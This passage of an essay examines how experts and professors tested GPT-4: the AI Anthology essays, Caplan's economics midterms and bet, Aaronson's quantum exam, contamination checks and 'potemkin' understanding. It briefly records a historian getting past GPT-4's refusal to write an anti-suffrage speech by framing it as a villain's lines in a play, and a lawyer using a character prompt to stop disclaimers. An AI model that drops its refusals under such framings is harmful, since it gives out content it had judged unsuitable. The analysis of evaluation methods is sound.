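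## Twenty experts given early access to GPT-4

Davis and Aaronson wrote their problems to find out where GPT-4 would go wrong. Eric Horvitz instead invited twenty outside experts to try the model before its release and write short essays on what such models could mean for humanity. Microsoft (2023) published the essays as the *AI Anthology*, in weekly batches from late May to late June. The contributors include economists, lawyers, doctors, a historian and a Nobel laureate in physics. Many of them mention what they asked GPT-4 and what they thought of the answers, so the collection is a useful record of how experts outside AI reacted to it. It is a much poorer guide to how well GPT-4 did, partly because of how Microsoft set up the project.

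### The design of the AI Anthology

Each contributor got confidential access to the model, three case studies and two questions. Horvitz asked how GPT-4 and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could guide the technology to bring the most benefit. Neither question is about how often the model is right, and someone could answer both without using the model. Because the questions also cover later models, a contributor could treat any mistake as temporary. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) describes tricking GPT-4 into writing a speech it had refused to write, then imagines future versions that would be harder to trick.

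The case studies, on education, science and medicine, came from Horvitz's own trials and were meant to inspire ideas. They may well have led to better prompts. John Anderson, president of the National Academy of Engineering, writes in *Generative AI in engineering education* that asking the right question appears to be key. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (2023), reports that he got his best results after he stopped wording prompts carefully. But the model had left Horvitz awestruck, and contributors received his case studies at the outset. After seeing a few striking examples, people may give a vague answer the benefit of the doubt, or they may feel let down when their own question gets an ordinary reply. Microsoft had no comparison group that worked without the examples, so we can't tell which happened more.

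Horvitz also stressed the importance of "maintaining an optimistic perspective", but some contributors were still critical. In *What should we want from machines?*, Acemoglu (2023) compares language models to an imaginary drug that makes people healthy and happy but leads them to withdraw from work and politics. In *Ethical AI needed now more than ever*, the development economist Anzetse Were warns of fraud and job losses in Africa. These worries are mostly about what people will do with a capable model, and the brief gave contributors little reason to ask whether the model was as capable as it looked.

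The experts started with different attitudes toward AI. In *Advanced AI*, Gallimore (2023), an engineering dean who has been a fan of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* since he was four, admits that one could call him biased toward AI. Marcia McNutt, a geophysicist and president of the National Academy of Sciences, opens *Primed for disappointment* by saying that "skepticism" would understate her attitude.

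Confidential access presumably made it harder for the contributors to discuss the model with colleagues, but GPT-4 had been public for more than two months when the first essays appeared. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which Were mentions, came at the end of March, so she wrote at least part of her essay after the release. The contributors don't say when they tried GPT-4, and they may not all have used the same version.

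Microsoft did not pay the experts, which removes one motive for praise, although early access to a much-discussed model is attractive in itself. The lack of pay also makes thorough testing less likely, because a busy volunteer writing a short essay has little reason to ask fifty questions and record every answer. Some contributors had other ties to Microsoft or OpenAI. In *A generative moment*, Cuéllar discloses that Microsoft had given money to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which he leads, and that the chair of its board also sits on Microsoft's board. He adds that this played no part in the invitation. Hadfield had advised OpenAI's policy researchers since 2018, according to the note below her essay, *AI's Striding Edge* (2023).

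Kristen DiCerbo, the chief learning officer of Khan Academy, already knew the model. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Could Change Schools & Change How We Test Students* (Toppo, 2025), she got access in autumn 2022 because OpenAI needed Khan Academy's help training GPT-4 to pass the biology exam that Gates had chosen. If Toppo means "training" literally, OpenAI prepared the model for that exam more directly than Gates might have wished. But journalists also use the word loosely, so this doesn't establish how OpenAI used Khan Academy's questions.

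### What the contributors asked GPT-4

Three of the twenty essays are about mental health and wellbeing. Of the other 17, ten describe at least one thing the author asked a model to do, two mention a trial without saying what the author asked, and five report no trial. Among those five, DiCerbo (2023) argues from a theory of how people learn in *AI, education, and humanity*. Mundel (2023), in *AI can help close the global health and development equity gap*, imagines uses for AI in poorer countries, and Perlmutter (2023), in *Reinventing deliberation*, proposes training AI to help political opponents reach agreement. Hadfield writes about access to legal advice. Pageler, in *Medical technology and the human touch*, asks how much of the excitement in medicine is hype, but doesn't report asking the model any medical questions.

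Some requests came from ordinary life. In *Quiet connections*, Kumah-Crystal (2023) describes using GPT-4 to read an audiologist's handwritten report on her 90-year-old grandmother in Ghana. An app turned a photograph of the report into garbled text, which she pasted into GPT-4. The model restored words such as "hertz" and "sensorineural", and with its help she worked out that her grandmother had age-related hearing loss and would benefit from hearing aids. Kumah-Crystal specialises in children's hormone disorders, so she could judge whether this reading was reasonable but was not the best person to catch a subtle mistake. Most people would also guess age-related hearing loss for a 90-year-old who finds that things have become "too quiet", so the restored words are better evidence than the diagnosis that GPT-4 had made sense of the report.

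Robert Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?* (2023), he describes giving GPT-4 a series of very tough clinical cases. He thought it reasoned about as well as a very good medical resident (a doctor still in specialist training). He doesn't give the cases or say how many there were, so readers can't calculate a success rate, as they can for Microsoft's later diagnosis studies. Wachter expected large benefits but could not say whether they would take two years or twenty. By April 2026 he had written a book on the subject, *A Giant Leap*, which he discussed on KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026).

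Other trials were more like a seminar. Colin Mayer, an emeritus professor at Oxford, questioned GPT-4 about pollution and company law for *AI's contributions and limitations to enhancing our humanity*. For *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, Farahany (2023) had GPT-4 summarise scientific articles and discuss philosophical problems.

| Contributor | Request | Faults reported | Change of view about the model | Doubts about the question or the tester |
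|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNutt | Facts about scientists and geology, first put to GPT-3.5 | Confused two geological ages | From sceptical to expecting AI research assistants | None |
| Anderson | Two engineering problems, edits to his essay | None in the problems; drafts needed checking | "Pleasantly surprised" | Prompt is key |
| Tao | Questions about a new mathematics paper | Fluent nonsense in mathematics | New expectations of software | Careful wording did not help |
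| Wachter | Hard clinical cases, administrative tasks | Not quite expert; invents things | Impressed; no earlier view given | Diagnosis is the hardest request |
| Kumah-Crystal | Meaning of a hearing report | None | None stated | None |
| Mayer | Business dilemmas, company law | Blurred legal tests and countries | None stated | None |
| Cuéllar | Legal doctrines, a dialogue, hip hop verses | Dull on one debate; invents things | None stated | Changed the prompt to avoid disclaimers |
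| Farahany | Summaries, philosophical problems | False facts, banal answers | None stated | Wary of being influenced |
| Gallimore | The future of engineering education | Short on specifics | None stated | None |
| Palmer | A speech against votes for the poor | Refusal was easy to get round | None stated | None |
| Acemoglu | Not given (several hours of use) | None from his own trial | Sceptical, then impressed | None |
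| Were | Not given (her own fields) | None from her own trial | None stated | None |

Only McNutt and Acemoglu clearly report that they had been sceptical and that GPT-4 did better than they expected. Most of the ten experts who describe a request to GPT-4 mention some weakness, but only McNutt and Mayer describe a factual mistake precisely enough to show what kind it was. Only Mayer and Gallimore quote a question along with part of the reply. Anderson's report of two right answers out of two is the closest any of the 17 essays comes to a score.

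Several contributors thought about their prompts, and Farahany wanted to stay alert to how the answers affected her thinking. But none of the 17 suggests that a good answer might have come from memory or from a hint, a possibility that worried Bubeck's team after each good answer. Acemoglu comes closest when he remarks that the models can produce text with "no direct analogue on the web", such as mathematical proofs explained in Shakespearean sonnets.

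This may be less careless than it sounds. Kumah-Crystal wanted to know what a report meant, and a correct explanation would have been just as useful to her even if a nearly identical one had been in GPT-4's training data. The source of an answer matters more for predicting how the model will do on unfamiliar problems. Several contributors made such predictions, about medicine or research, so they had more reason to worry about the source than their essays show.

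### McNutt's geology and Anderson's engineering

McNutt had already tried GPT-3.5 and decided it was not ready for general use. She had expected it to be bad at weighing people's achievements, but not to make things up. Its answers wrongly listed colleagues as winners of the National Medal of Science and credited some of them with other people's discoveries. It also got a basic geology question wrong, one whose answer scientists had agreed on for more than fifty years. But she admired how well it put scientific jargon into plain words.

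When McNutt put the same questions to GPT-4, the answers were far more accurate, and she saw no invented honours or misplaced discoveries. But GPT-4 confused the age of a volcano with the age of the seafloor on which it had erupted. These ages can differ greatly. The volcanoes on the island of Hawaii, for example, are less than about a million years old, while the seafloor beneath them is roughly 90 million. A non-geologist would have trouble spotting this kind of mistake, because the wrong number is the real age of something else in the same place.

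She concluded that AI research assistants were on their way, but she would not yet count on GPT-4 to "ace a university-level science test".

She also tried some practical uses, such as checking potential committee members for conflicts of interest, and found the results promising. She seems to have thought of GPT-4 as summarising the pages a web search would list. When OpenAI first released GPT-4, it couldn't open web pages and wrote from what it had learned in training. If her version worked the same way, its failure to find a conflict would be little evidence that a candidate had none, and any conflict it reported could be made up, like GPT-3.5's medals.

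Anderson, a former professor of chemical engineering, set two problems that a teacher might give an undergraduate. The first was to use thermal data to find a material's heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree. In the simplest case, this means dividing the heat supplied by the rise in temperature.

The second problem, about turbulent flow through a pipe, was harder. A standard equation for the loss of pressure is Δp = f · (L/D) · (ρv²/2), where L and D are the length and diameter of the pipe, ρ is the density of the liquid and v is its speed. The friction factor f depends on the speed. A student who is given the speed can find f from a chart or a formula, but one who has to solve for the speed must guess f, calculate a speed, correct f and repeat until the values stop changing. Anderson doesn't say whether his problem gave the speed.

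He gave both answers an A, partly because GPT-4 chose the correct equations, converted the data to consistent units and laid out each solution clearly. Writing out the solutions may also have helped with the arithmetic, since GPT-4 made more mistakes when it answered immediately. Still, these are standard types of problem with many worked examples in textbooks, and two right answers are compatible with a success rate as low as 22%.

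### Why the two presidents judged GPT-4 differently

Anderson and McNutt disagree less than it seems. Anderson marked two answers, while McNutt predicted the result of a whole test that she had not given. If GPT-4 could solve 90% of the problems in some undergraduate course, it would get two out of two right 81% of the time, but at least 19 out of 20 right only 39% of the time. After seeing the same two answers, one person could fairly give both an A and another could fairly not count on a top mark in the exam.

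They also asked different kinds of questions. Anderson's problems included the necessary data and could be solved with a method that appears in many textbooks. McNutt asked about particular people and places. Fewer documents mention whether a given geophysicist won a given medal, and GPT-4 could not work this out from general principles, so it was more likely to invent an answer. The two presidents' opinions might well have depended partly on which questions they asked.

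Their experience differed as well. McNutt had caught GPT-3.5 inventing facts, so she knew what to look for and had reason to be cautious. Anderson mentions no earlier trial. He compares GPT-4 to the electronic calculator, which his college banned from exams in the 1970s and allowed three years later. He found that its drafts needed editing and fact-checking, but pointed out that so does a human expert's work. McNutt objected that nobody can hold a model to account for what it writes, and that it provides no trail of evidence. Anderson's two solutions included the working, so this objection applies more to her factual questions than to his calculations.

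Other evidence partly supports both McNutt and Anderson. GPT-4's top grade in AP Biology suggests that McNutt was too pessimistic about at least one introductory subject. But later that year it got only about half the marks on Davis and Aaronson's problems, even with calculation tools, which fits her caution better than Anderson's two As. She was right to add "Yet", since by 2026 a model had outscored every human candidate in natural sciences at the University of Tokyo.

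### Questions with no pass mark

McNutt and Anderson could tell when an answer was wrong, but Gallimore asked GPT-4 to predict how colleges would teach engineering in 2030 and 2050. He described himself in the prompt, telling it to answer as someone who works on space technology, runs a well-known engineering college and has loved science fiction all his life. He found the reply short on specifics but "remarkable", because it drew on many of his own college's principles, such as interdisciplinary work and equity.

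The description in the prompt may explain much of this. Engineering deans often praise interdisciplinary work, so a model continuing text in a dean's voice is likely to praise it too. Sejnowski's idea that a language model mirrors its interviewer fits this case well. Gallimore could have tested it by removing the description, or by asking in the voice of a dean with opposite views and checking whether GPT-4 agreed with that dean. He could agree or disagree with the reply he got, but he had no way to score it as right or wrong. He did object to one word, writing that engineers "must", not "may", play a crucial role in making sure that AI benefits people.

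Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, tried a much wider range of requests. Some had answers a lawyer could check, such as an explanation of *jus cogens*, the rules of international law that no treaty can override. Others did not, such as a lively imagined conversation with the political philosopher Judith Shklar, or hip hop verses that combined a set of principles on genetic engineering with the Jedi from *Star Wars*. Probably nobody had written those verses before, so they are decent evidence that GPT-4 could combine two distant subjects on request, though they can't show whether it understood either one.

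Cuéllar's overall impression was of "a verbose person relatively well-versed in any subject I mentioned". His main criticism of a particular answer was that GPT-4 had trouble producing anything interesting about the act-omission distinction, which concerns whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Being interesting is a higher standard than being correct, and another lawyer might apply it differently. When GPT-4's replies kept repeating that it was only a language model and couldn't answer deep moral questions, he told it to play an insecure but brilliant character. The conversation became livelier, so the dull replies had come partly from the model's default style.

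Mayer found checkable mistakes in GPT-4's answers to an open question. He asked about companies that had to choose between a profitable strategy and a less profitable one that did less damage to the environment, and GPT-4 described the dilemma well. When he moved on to the law, it failed to separate subjective tests from objective ones. Subjective tests depend on whether a director honestly believed that a decision was good for the company, while objective tests depend on what a reasonable director would have done. GPT-4 also sometimes wrongly applied information about one country's law to another.

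Mayer concluded from this that the more specific a human situation is, the harder it is for AI to give information that fits it, and that AI by definition cannot fully appreciate such circumstances. His examples don't support such a broad conclusion. Law students also confuse two countries' laws, and they can correct the mistake by learning more law. Mayer needed an argument that no amount of further training could fix such mistakes in AI. He compared AI trying to enter a human mind to people trying to enter the mind of a cat, but the legal errors aren't evidence for that comparison.

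### Repeating old questions on a newer model

McNutt asked GPT-4 the same questions she had asked GPT-3.5, which ruled out easier questions as the reason for any improvement. She also knew where GPT-3.5 had gone wrong, so she could check those points.

Chance can still mislead someone who repeats only the questions a model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right. A tester asks each question once, then repeats the ten it got wrong. The same model will now get about five of them right and will seem to have improved a great deal. The remedy is to ask the old model those questions again too, preferably several times. McNutt knew that the wording of answers could vary slightly when a question was repeated, but she doesn't say whether she retested the old model. Her comparison covered several kinds of error, so chance probably explains only a small part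 of the difference.

Testers also can't tell whether a newer model has become worse at something if they only repeat questions that an older model got wrong, because the newer model can only do better or fail again on those. To find a decline, they have to repeat the questions the older model got right too. Even then, they may miss faults that only the newer model has.

It is also hard to know why the invented honours disappeared. GPT-4 may have learned who had won the medal, or it may have become more likely to leave out honours when it lacked the information. McNutt noticed that it phrased things cautiously and refused to give personal details about people who were not public figures. Both changes are welcome, but only learning more about who won what would help someone who needs a complete list of a scientist's awards. McNutt could have distinguished the two explanations by counting how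 many of her colleagues' real honours each model mentioned.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned from McNutt's questions, because most of its training data ended in 2021. OpenAI may have trained it to invent fewer facts in general, which would be a real improvement rather than a flaw in the test. A model is more likely to have trained on test questions that people publish or reuse for years. Asking about a different group of scientists would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond the original names.

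Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, also asked both models for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor. GPT-3.5 wrote it, while GPT-4 refused and defended voting as a protection against tyranny. She then told GPT-4 that a villain would deliver the speech in a play that ended up supporting voting rights, and it wrote the speech and wished her luck.

Palmer counted GPT-4's refusal as progress, though a test that scored only whether the model produced the speech would have recorded a decline. The second request showed that GPT-4 could write the speech all along, so the two models had differed in how they responded to a direct request, not in ability. Writing the speech for a play was less clearly a failure, because villains in plays do need speeches and GPT-4 could not check whether the play existed.

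McNutt was most impressed by the "vast improvement" in "such a short time". But Microsoft's staff had seen GPT-4 in September 2022, before the public could use GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. The time between her two trials depended mostly on when she got access to each model, so it may have made OpenAI's progress look faster than it was.

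## Two professors' exams and the suspicion of memorised answers

McNutt put her old questions to GPT-4 and took the better answers as a sign of progress. The economist Bryan Caplan also gave GPT-4 an exam he had tried on an earlier model, but when it did well, he suspected that its training data included the answers, which he had published on his blog about two months before GPT-4 came out.

### ChatGPT's D and the bet

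Caplan teaches at George Mason University. By January 2023 many of his friends were excited about ChatGPT, and the economist Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students. To test this, Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. The exam had six statements to label true or false, worth 10 marks each, and two short-answer questions worth 20 each. For each true-or-false statement, the right label earned only 2 marks and the explanation up to 8, so guessing earned little.

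Caplan expected ChatGPT to get a C−, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans but show little comprehension. It got 31 out of 100, he reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Among other mistakes, it confused absolute with comparative advantage. Americans have an absolute advantage in steel if they make more of it per hour than Mexicans do. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less of something else to make it than Mexicans do, and comparative advantage determines who should specialise in steel.

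This was a better test than most informal demonstrations, because Caplan already had an answer key, a grading scale and real students to compare ChatGPT with. But he knew he was marking ChatGPT's answers, and he admitted that readers could suspect him of bias. Scott Aaronson told him that he was like someone who calls a chess-playing horse unimpressive for winning only three games out of ten. Caplan replied that ChatGPT was not amazing "for now". Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, recounts this exchange in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and thought it was a good moment to offer Caplan a bet.

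Caplan sets out the terms in *AI Bet!* By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice and mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the system gets an A or A− on at least five. Each man stakes $500. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one. Caplan had won all of his more than twenty earlier bets, mostly by betting against dramatic predictions. He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like "a mass hysteria".

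The system gets only one attempt at each exam, so nobody can pick out its best answers. But the terms don't cover contamination. If Caplan posts an exam online and a later model trains on it, an A on that exam still counts.

### Two markings of GPT-4's answers

As soon as GPT-4 came out, Barnett gave it the same midterm. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, ran the exam separately, and Caplan marked the answers from Gray's run in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

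| Question (marks available) | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licences for mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to education (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
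| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Both men gave GPT-4 an A, which required a score of at least 60. Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett had bet money on a good result but gave a lower total than Caplan, so he probably wasn't being deliberately generous.

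The totals agree much better than the marks on individual questions, where the gaps add up to 31 points. Some of the disagreement came from the model, which answered "false" to the question about credit markets in Gray's run and "true" in Barnett's. The rest came from the markers, and Barnett warned that he had never taught the subject. Two strict markings that both end in an A are decent evidence about GPT-4's performance on the exam as a whole, but the mark on any one question is weak evidence.

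Neither man objected to a flaw in the answers to the last question. An American can make 7 units of steel or 3 meals in an hour, and a Mexican 1 unit of steel or 2 meals. In both runs, GPT-4 calculated that together they make 4 units of steel and 2.5 meals if each splits the hour equally, and 7 units of steel and 2 meals if each specialises completely. GPT-4 presented specialising as a gain, but it yields half a meal less, so it is a gain only if the extra steel is worth more than that. A clearer example would have the Mexican make only meals and the American spend ten minutes on meals and the rest on steel, which gives the same 2.5 meals and nearly 6 units of steel. Barnett mentions a "minor calculation error" without saying what it was. Both men may have been looking for the right idea and not checked the figures closely.

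GPT-4 did worst on the question about mechanics. Caplan's answer was that if licensing doesn't improve mechanics' work, it will "definitely" raise their wages, because fewer people can enter the trade. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that an easy licence might not keep anyone out, and GPT-4 had made the same point in Barnett's run. One of Caplan's readers reported that GPT-4 gave the expected answer, with the right reasoning, once "definitely" was changed to "almost certainly". So the low mark partly reflects a disagreement about what the question assumed.

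Caplan gave GPT-4 full marks on two questions, both about what a named economist had argued in print. A model trained on an enormous amount of text has an obvious advantage on such questions. If we replace those two marks with GPT-4's average on the other true-or-false questions, its total falls to 63.5, which is still just enough for an A.

Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He thought the "most natural explanation" was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post, but several knowledgeable friends assured him there was no new training data. They were probably right, since most of GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before Caplan set the exam. He accepted that his base rates had led to a wrong prediction but did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

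### Why a strong result makes a sceptic suspect the test

Caplan's suspicion can follow from ordinary probability, though it may look like an excuse. Before seeing a model's answers, a sceptic might consider three possibilities: the model has the ability that the exam is meant to show; it lacks the ability, but a flaw in the test could let it do well anyway; or it lacks the ability and the test is sound.

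| Possibility | Before the test | Chance of a strong result | After a strong result | After a second, on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 5% | 0.9 | 25% | 77% |
| Unable, flawed test | 15% | 0.8 | 66% | 22% |
| Unable, sound test | 80% | 0.02 | 9% | 1% |

By Bayes' rule, the sceptic multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a strong result under that possibility. The products are 0.045, 0.12 and 0.016, which add up to 0.181. Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities, so the probability of ability rises to 0.045/0.181, or 25%. The sceptic is now five times as confident in the model as before, but still thinks a problem with the test is much more likely than ability.

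This happens because the result is strong evidence against the possibility that the test was sound and the model incapable, but only weak evidence for ability over a flaw. The probability of a strong result is 0.9 if the model is capable and 0.8 if the test is flawed, so the odds of ability against a flaw move only from 1:3 to 3:8. For the same reason, more evidence of this kind barely helps, and a second strong result with the same possible flaw would raise the probability of ability only to 30%.

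A fresh test helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose it removes the flaw nine times in ten. If the first result was due to a flaw, the chance of another strong result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.1, compared with 0.9 if the model is able. After another strong result, the probability that the model is able therefore rises to 77%. A weak result would have lowered it to about 4%, so the test could have provided strong evidence for or against the sceptic's view.

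The conclusion depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Someone who gave ability a 50% chance, and kept the other two possibilities in the same proportion, would put it at 86% after the first strong result and see little reason to question the test. Someone who started at 5% but never considered that the exam might be flawed would jump to 70%. Two people can therefore read the same transcript, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the model is able or the exam is bad.

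The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed telepathy experiments in this way in his posthumous 2003 textbook, *Probability Theory*. In one experiment, a woman had to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right 9,410 times out of 37,100, when luck alone would give about 7,420. Jaynes agreed that luck could not explain this, but he still did not believe in telepathy, because error and trickery had been more plausible from the start and explained the score just as well. More correct guesses under the same conditions would mostly make him more confident that someone was cheating.

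Jaynes's argument can be abused, because a sceptic who thinks of a new flaw after every good result never has to change their mind. A sceptic is more convincing if they name the suspected flaw in advance and then run a test without it. There was also less reason to doubt language models than telepathy, because the models had been improving visibly for years. Five percent may have been a reasonable or even generous starting point for telepathy, but it was arguably too low for GPT-4 on an undergraduate midterm.

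### Caplan's fresh test and the state of the bet

Caplan soon ran such a test with an exam for a course he had never taught before, so none of his earlier exams could have helped GPT-4. He published the result on 3 April 2023 in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, the disciple who would not believe in the resurrection until he touched Jesus's wounds.

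Some of the answers were hard to explain by memorisation. Caplan described a pandemic measure that would save 800,000 life-years but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, and asked how large the population must be for the measure to do more harm than good. GPT-4 calculated that 0.01 × P exceeds 800,000 when the population P is above 80 million, and got full marks. The calculation is easy, but GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have contained it with the same figures.

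Other questions gave GPT-4 more chance to rely on hints or recall. One asked how Caplan explains why liberal Californians move to conservative Texas, and included the hint "Actions speak louder than words." GPT-4 attributed the hint to Caplan, built its answer around it and got 13 marks out of 15. The hint gave away a little of the answer, though his students had it too. Another question was about Caplan's essay on unpaid internships, which GPT-4 may have read. His students could also read it, so this is a flaw only if the exam is supposed to show reasoning without recall.

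The marking was also open to dispute. Caplan took off five marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because GPT-4 had missed what he called the real point of a basic income experiment, which was to convince believers that the policy is misguided. A commenter complained that he was docking marks for disagreeing with his politics. If so, the score understated GPT-4's ability, and a later model could score higher just by learning Caplan's views.

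The new test changed Caplan's mind about GPT-4. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said that only contamination could have justified his original scepticism, and that the new test had ruled it out. He now expected to lose the bet. But he had expected AI to have very little economic effect, so the effect could be ten times larger "and still not be huge".

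Caplan's remaining 10–15% chance of winning implies quite a high opinion of future models. If the six exams are independent and a system has a 90% chance of an A on each, it gets at least five As 89% of the time. A single A could not justify that figure by itself, but he was also allowing for nearly six more years of progress.

The deadline is more than two years away. An undated listing on the prediction market Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, puts Caplan's chance of winning at 7%. When he announced *Another End-of-the-World Bet* in April 2026, Caplan acknowledged that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffed at the idea that it would destroy the world.

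### How people check for contamination

Writing a new exam takes an expert's time, so testers often try to find out whether an old one is contaminated. The most direct way is to search the training data for the questions. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies keep the data secret. OpenAI's own search for GPT-4's exam questions could miss reworded questions and flag harmless passages.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 the title of a programming problem, and it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the contest's round number was off by one. GPT-4 could not open web pages, so it must have learned the link in training. Output like this is strong evidence that a model has seen a problem before. Failing to find any is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn from a text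 without being able to recite it.

Oren and colleagues proposed a statistical test for memorisation in 2023 that uses the order of the questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should on average assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it has probably trained on the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, and works best with a long list of questions. Caplan's exam had only eight, split into two parts that would have to be shuffled separately.

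Testers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the training data's cutoff date, as Narayanan and Kapoor did. They need only the dates of the questions and of the cutoff. But the newer questions may be harder, and the cutoff date a developer gives may not cover later rounds of training.

Finally, a tester can rewrite the old questions. If Caplan had changed the amounts of steel and meals, a model that had memorised his answer would have given the old figures. But the new figures could accidentally make the question harder, and a model that had learned the method from many similar exercises would still pass. Whether passing that way is a problem depends on what the tester wants to know, since it is generally accepted that students practise on old exams too.

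A new test avoids most of these difficulties, but it stops being new once it is published. Bubeck's team published their egg puzzle, and Caplan posted his new exam and the answers online.

### Aaronson's quantum computing final

In April 2023, Scott Aaronson, who had defended ChatGPT's D, gave GPT-4 his 2019 final exam for an introduction to quantum information science, an honours course for advanced undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, according to *ChatGPT 4 gets B on quantum information* (2023). Caplan had used a new exam, while Aaronson used an old one that he believed had stayed private, after double-checking that it had never been on the public internet. A former student could still have shared it somewhere, and Aaronson's lecture notes were online, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the questions with their answers.

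Aaronson marked the exam with his teaching assistant, Justin Yirka. *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* reports a score of 69 out of 100, which Aaronson considered a B. Students had averaged about 74, although many of the weaker ones had dropped the course before the final. Using a second marker improved on Caplan's procedure, but Yirka also knew that the answers came from GPT-4. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI, but he published the answers and the reasons for the marks, so readers can check his marking.

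GPT-4 did best on true-or-false and conceptual questions, which many students had found hardest. It did worst on calculations, where it often chose the right calculation but made a mistake carrying it out. The second problem, for example, involved density matrices, which are tables of numbers that describe the state of a quantum system. GPT-4 got the matrix for the whole system wrong, but then took roughly the right steps to calculate the smaller matrix for one of its parts.

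This pattern is some evidence against contamination. A model that had memorised the answer key should have been able to copy out a matrix as easily as a conceptual answer. The pattern fits much better with a model that had learned the subject from textbooks and was bad at arithmetic. But true-or-false questions are the easiest to guess, so the contrast may exaggerate how well GPT-4 understood the concepts.

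At Yirka's suggestion, Aaronson then showed GPT-4 its answers to the second problem with the markers' comments, and asked whether it wanted to argue for a higher grade. GPT-4 agreed that its matrix was wrong but requested an extra point because its approach had been correct. Aaronson found it disconcerting that the "grade-grubbing" began immediately. The reply shows that GPT-4 could write a student's appeal, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 cared about the mark, because Aaronson had invited it to argue.

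By September 2025, Aaronson was judging models on his own research. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he describes asking GPT-5 for help with a proof about what quantum computers can do with access to a black box. Its first suggestion was wrong. Aaronson told it how he knew, it tried again, and after a few rounds it gave him something useful, much as a graduate student might. He thought GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a correct and good research paper alone, but could help an expert who was stuck. Because the problem was unsolved, memorisation is a much weaker explanation here than in an exam. But it is hard to tell the model's contribution from the expert's, as it was in Eldan's long conversations with GPT-4.

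### Exams designed for people

The doubt about what GPT-4's top grade in AP Biology meant also applies to professors' exams, even new ones. The economist Steven Landsburg tried nine questions from his recent finals for a second-year course at the University of Rochester. He reports in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that ChatGPT got 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 got 4. A student with the top score in Caplan's class, 74 out of 90, would be very unlikely to do that badly in Landsburg's. The two professors marked differently, but strictness alone can hardly explain a gap of 70 marks.

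Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain in general terms how this can happen. An examiner can't ask everything about a concept, so a good exam relies on a few questions, which they call "keystone" questions, that only someone who understands the concept will get right. A few are enough to test people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose that every student who misunderstands comparative advantage either confuses it with absolute advantage or believes that trade helps only the richer country. Two questions, one for each mistake, would catch them all. But a model that misunderstands the concept in some third way could get both right.

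Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. When a model answers the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept, they call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their argument applies to AP exams such as the one Bill Gates chose.

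To look for potemkins, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. A model first had to define a concept, the keystone question, and then use it by recognising, producing or editing examples. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time at producing examples and at editing them. For recognising examples, the failure score was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so a little over a quarter of those answers were wrong. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

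The last example is the most persuasive, because a person who could explain the scheme and hear the mistake would rarely make it. The percentages are harder to interpret. Many students can also recite a definition that they can't use, and Caplan gives them a C−. If defining a concept correctly doesn't reliably show that a person understands it, then a model that defines a concept and misuses it may be failing in a familiar human way. Showing otherwise would require knowing how often people who define these concepts correctly also misuse them.

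The 40% figure also doesn't apply to Caplan's or Aaronson's exam, since both exams required students to use concepts as well as define them. But the general argument doesn't depend on that figure, and it concerns a problem that a new test can't solve. If Caplan writes a new exam every year, he will keep looking for the mistakes his students make, and may never ask the question that would expose a mistake only a model makes.

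## A microbiologist's unpublished hypothesis and the suspicion of a leak

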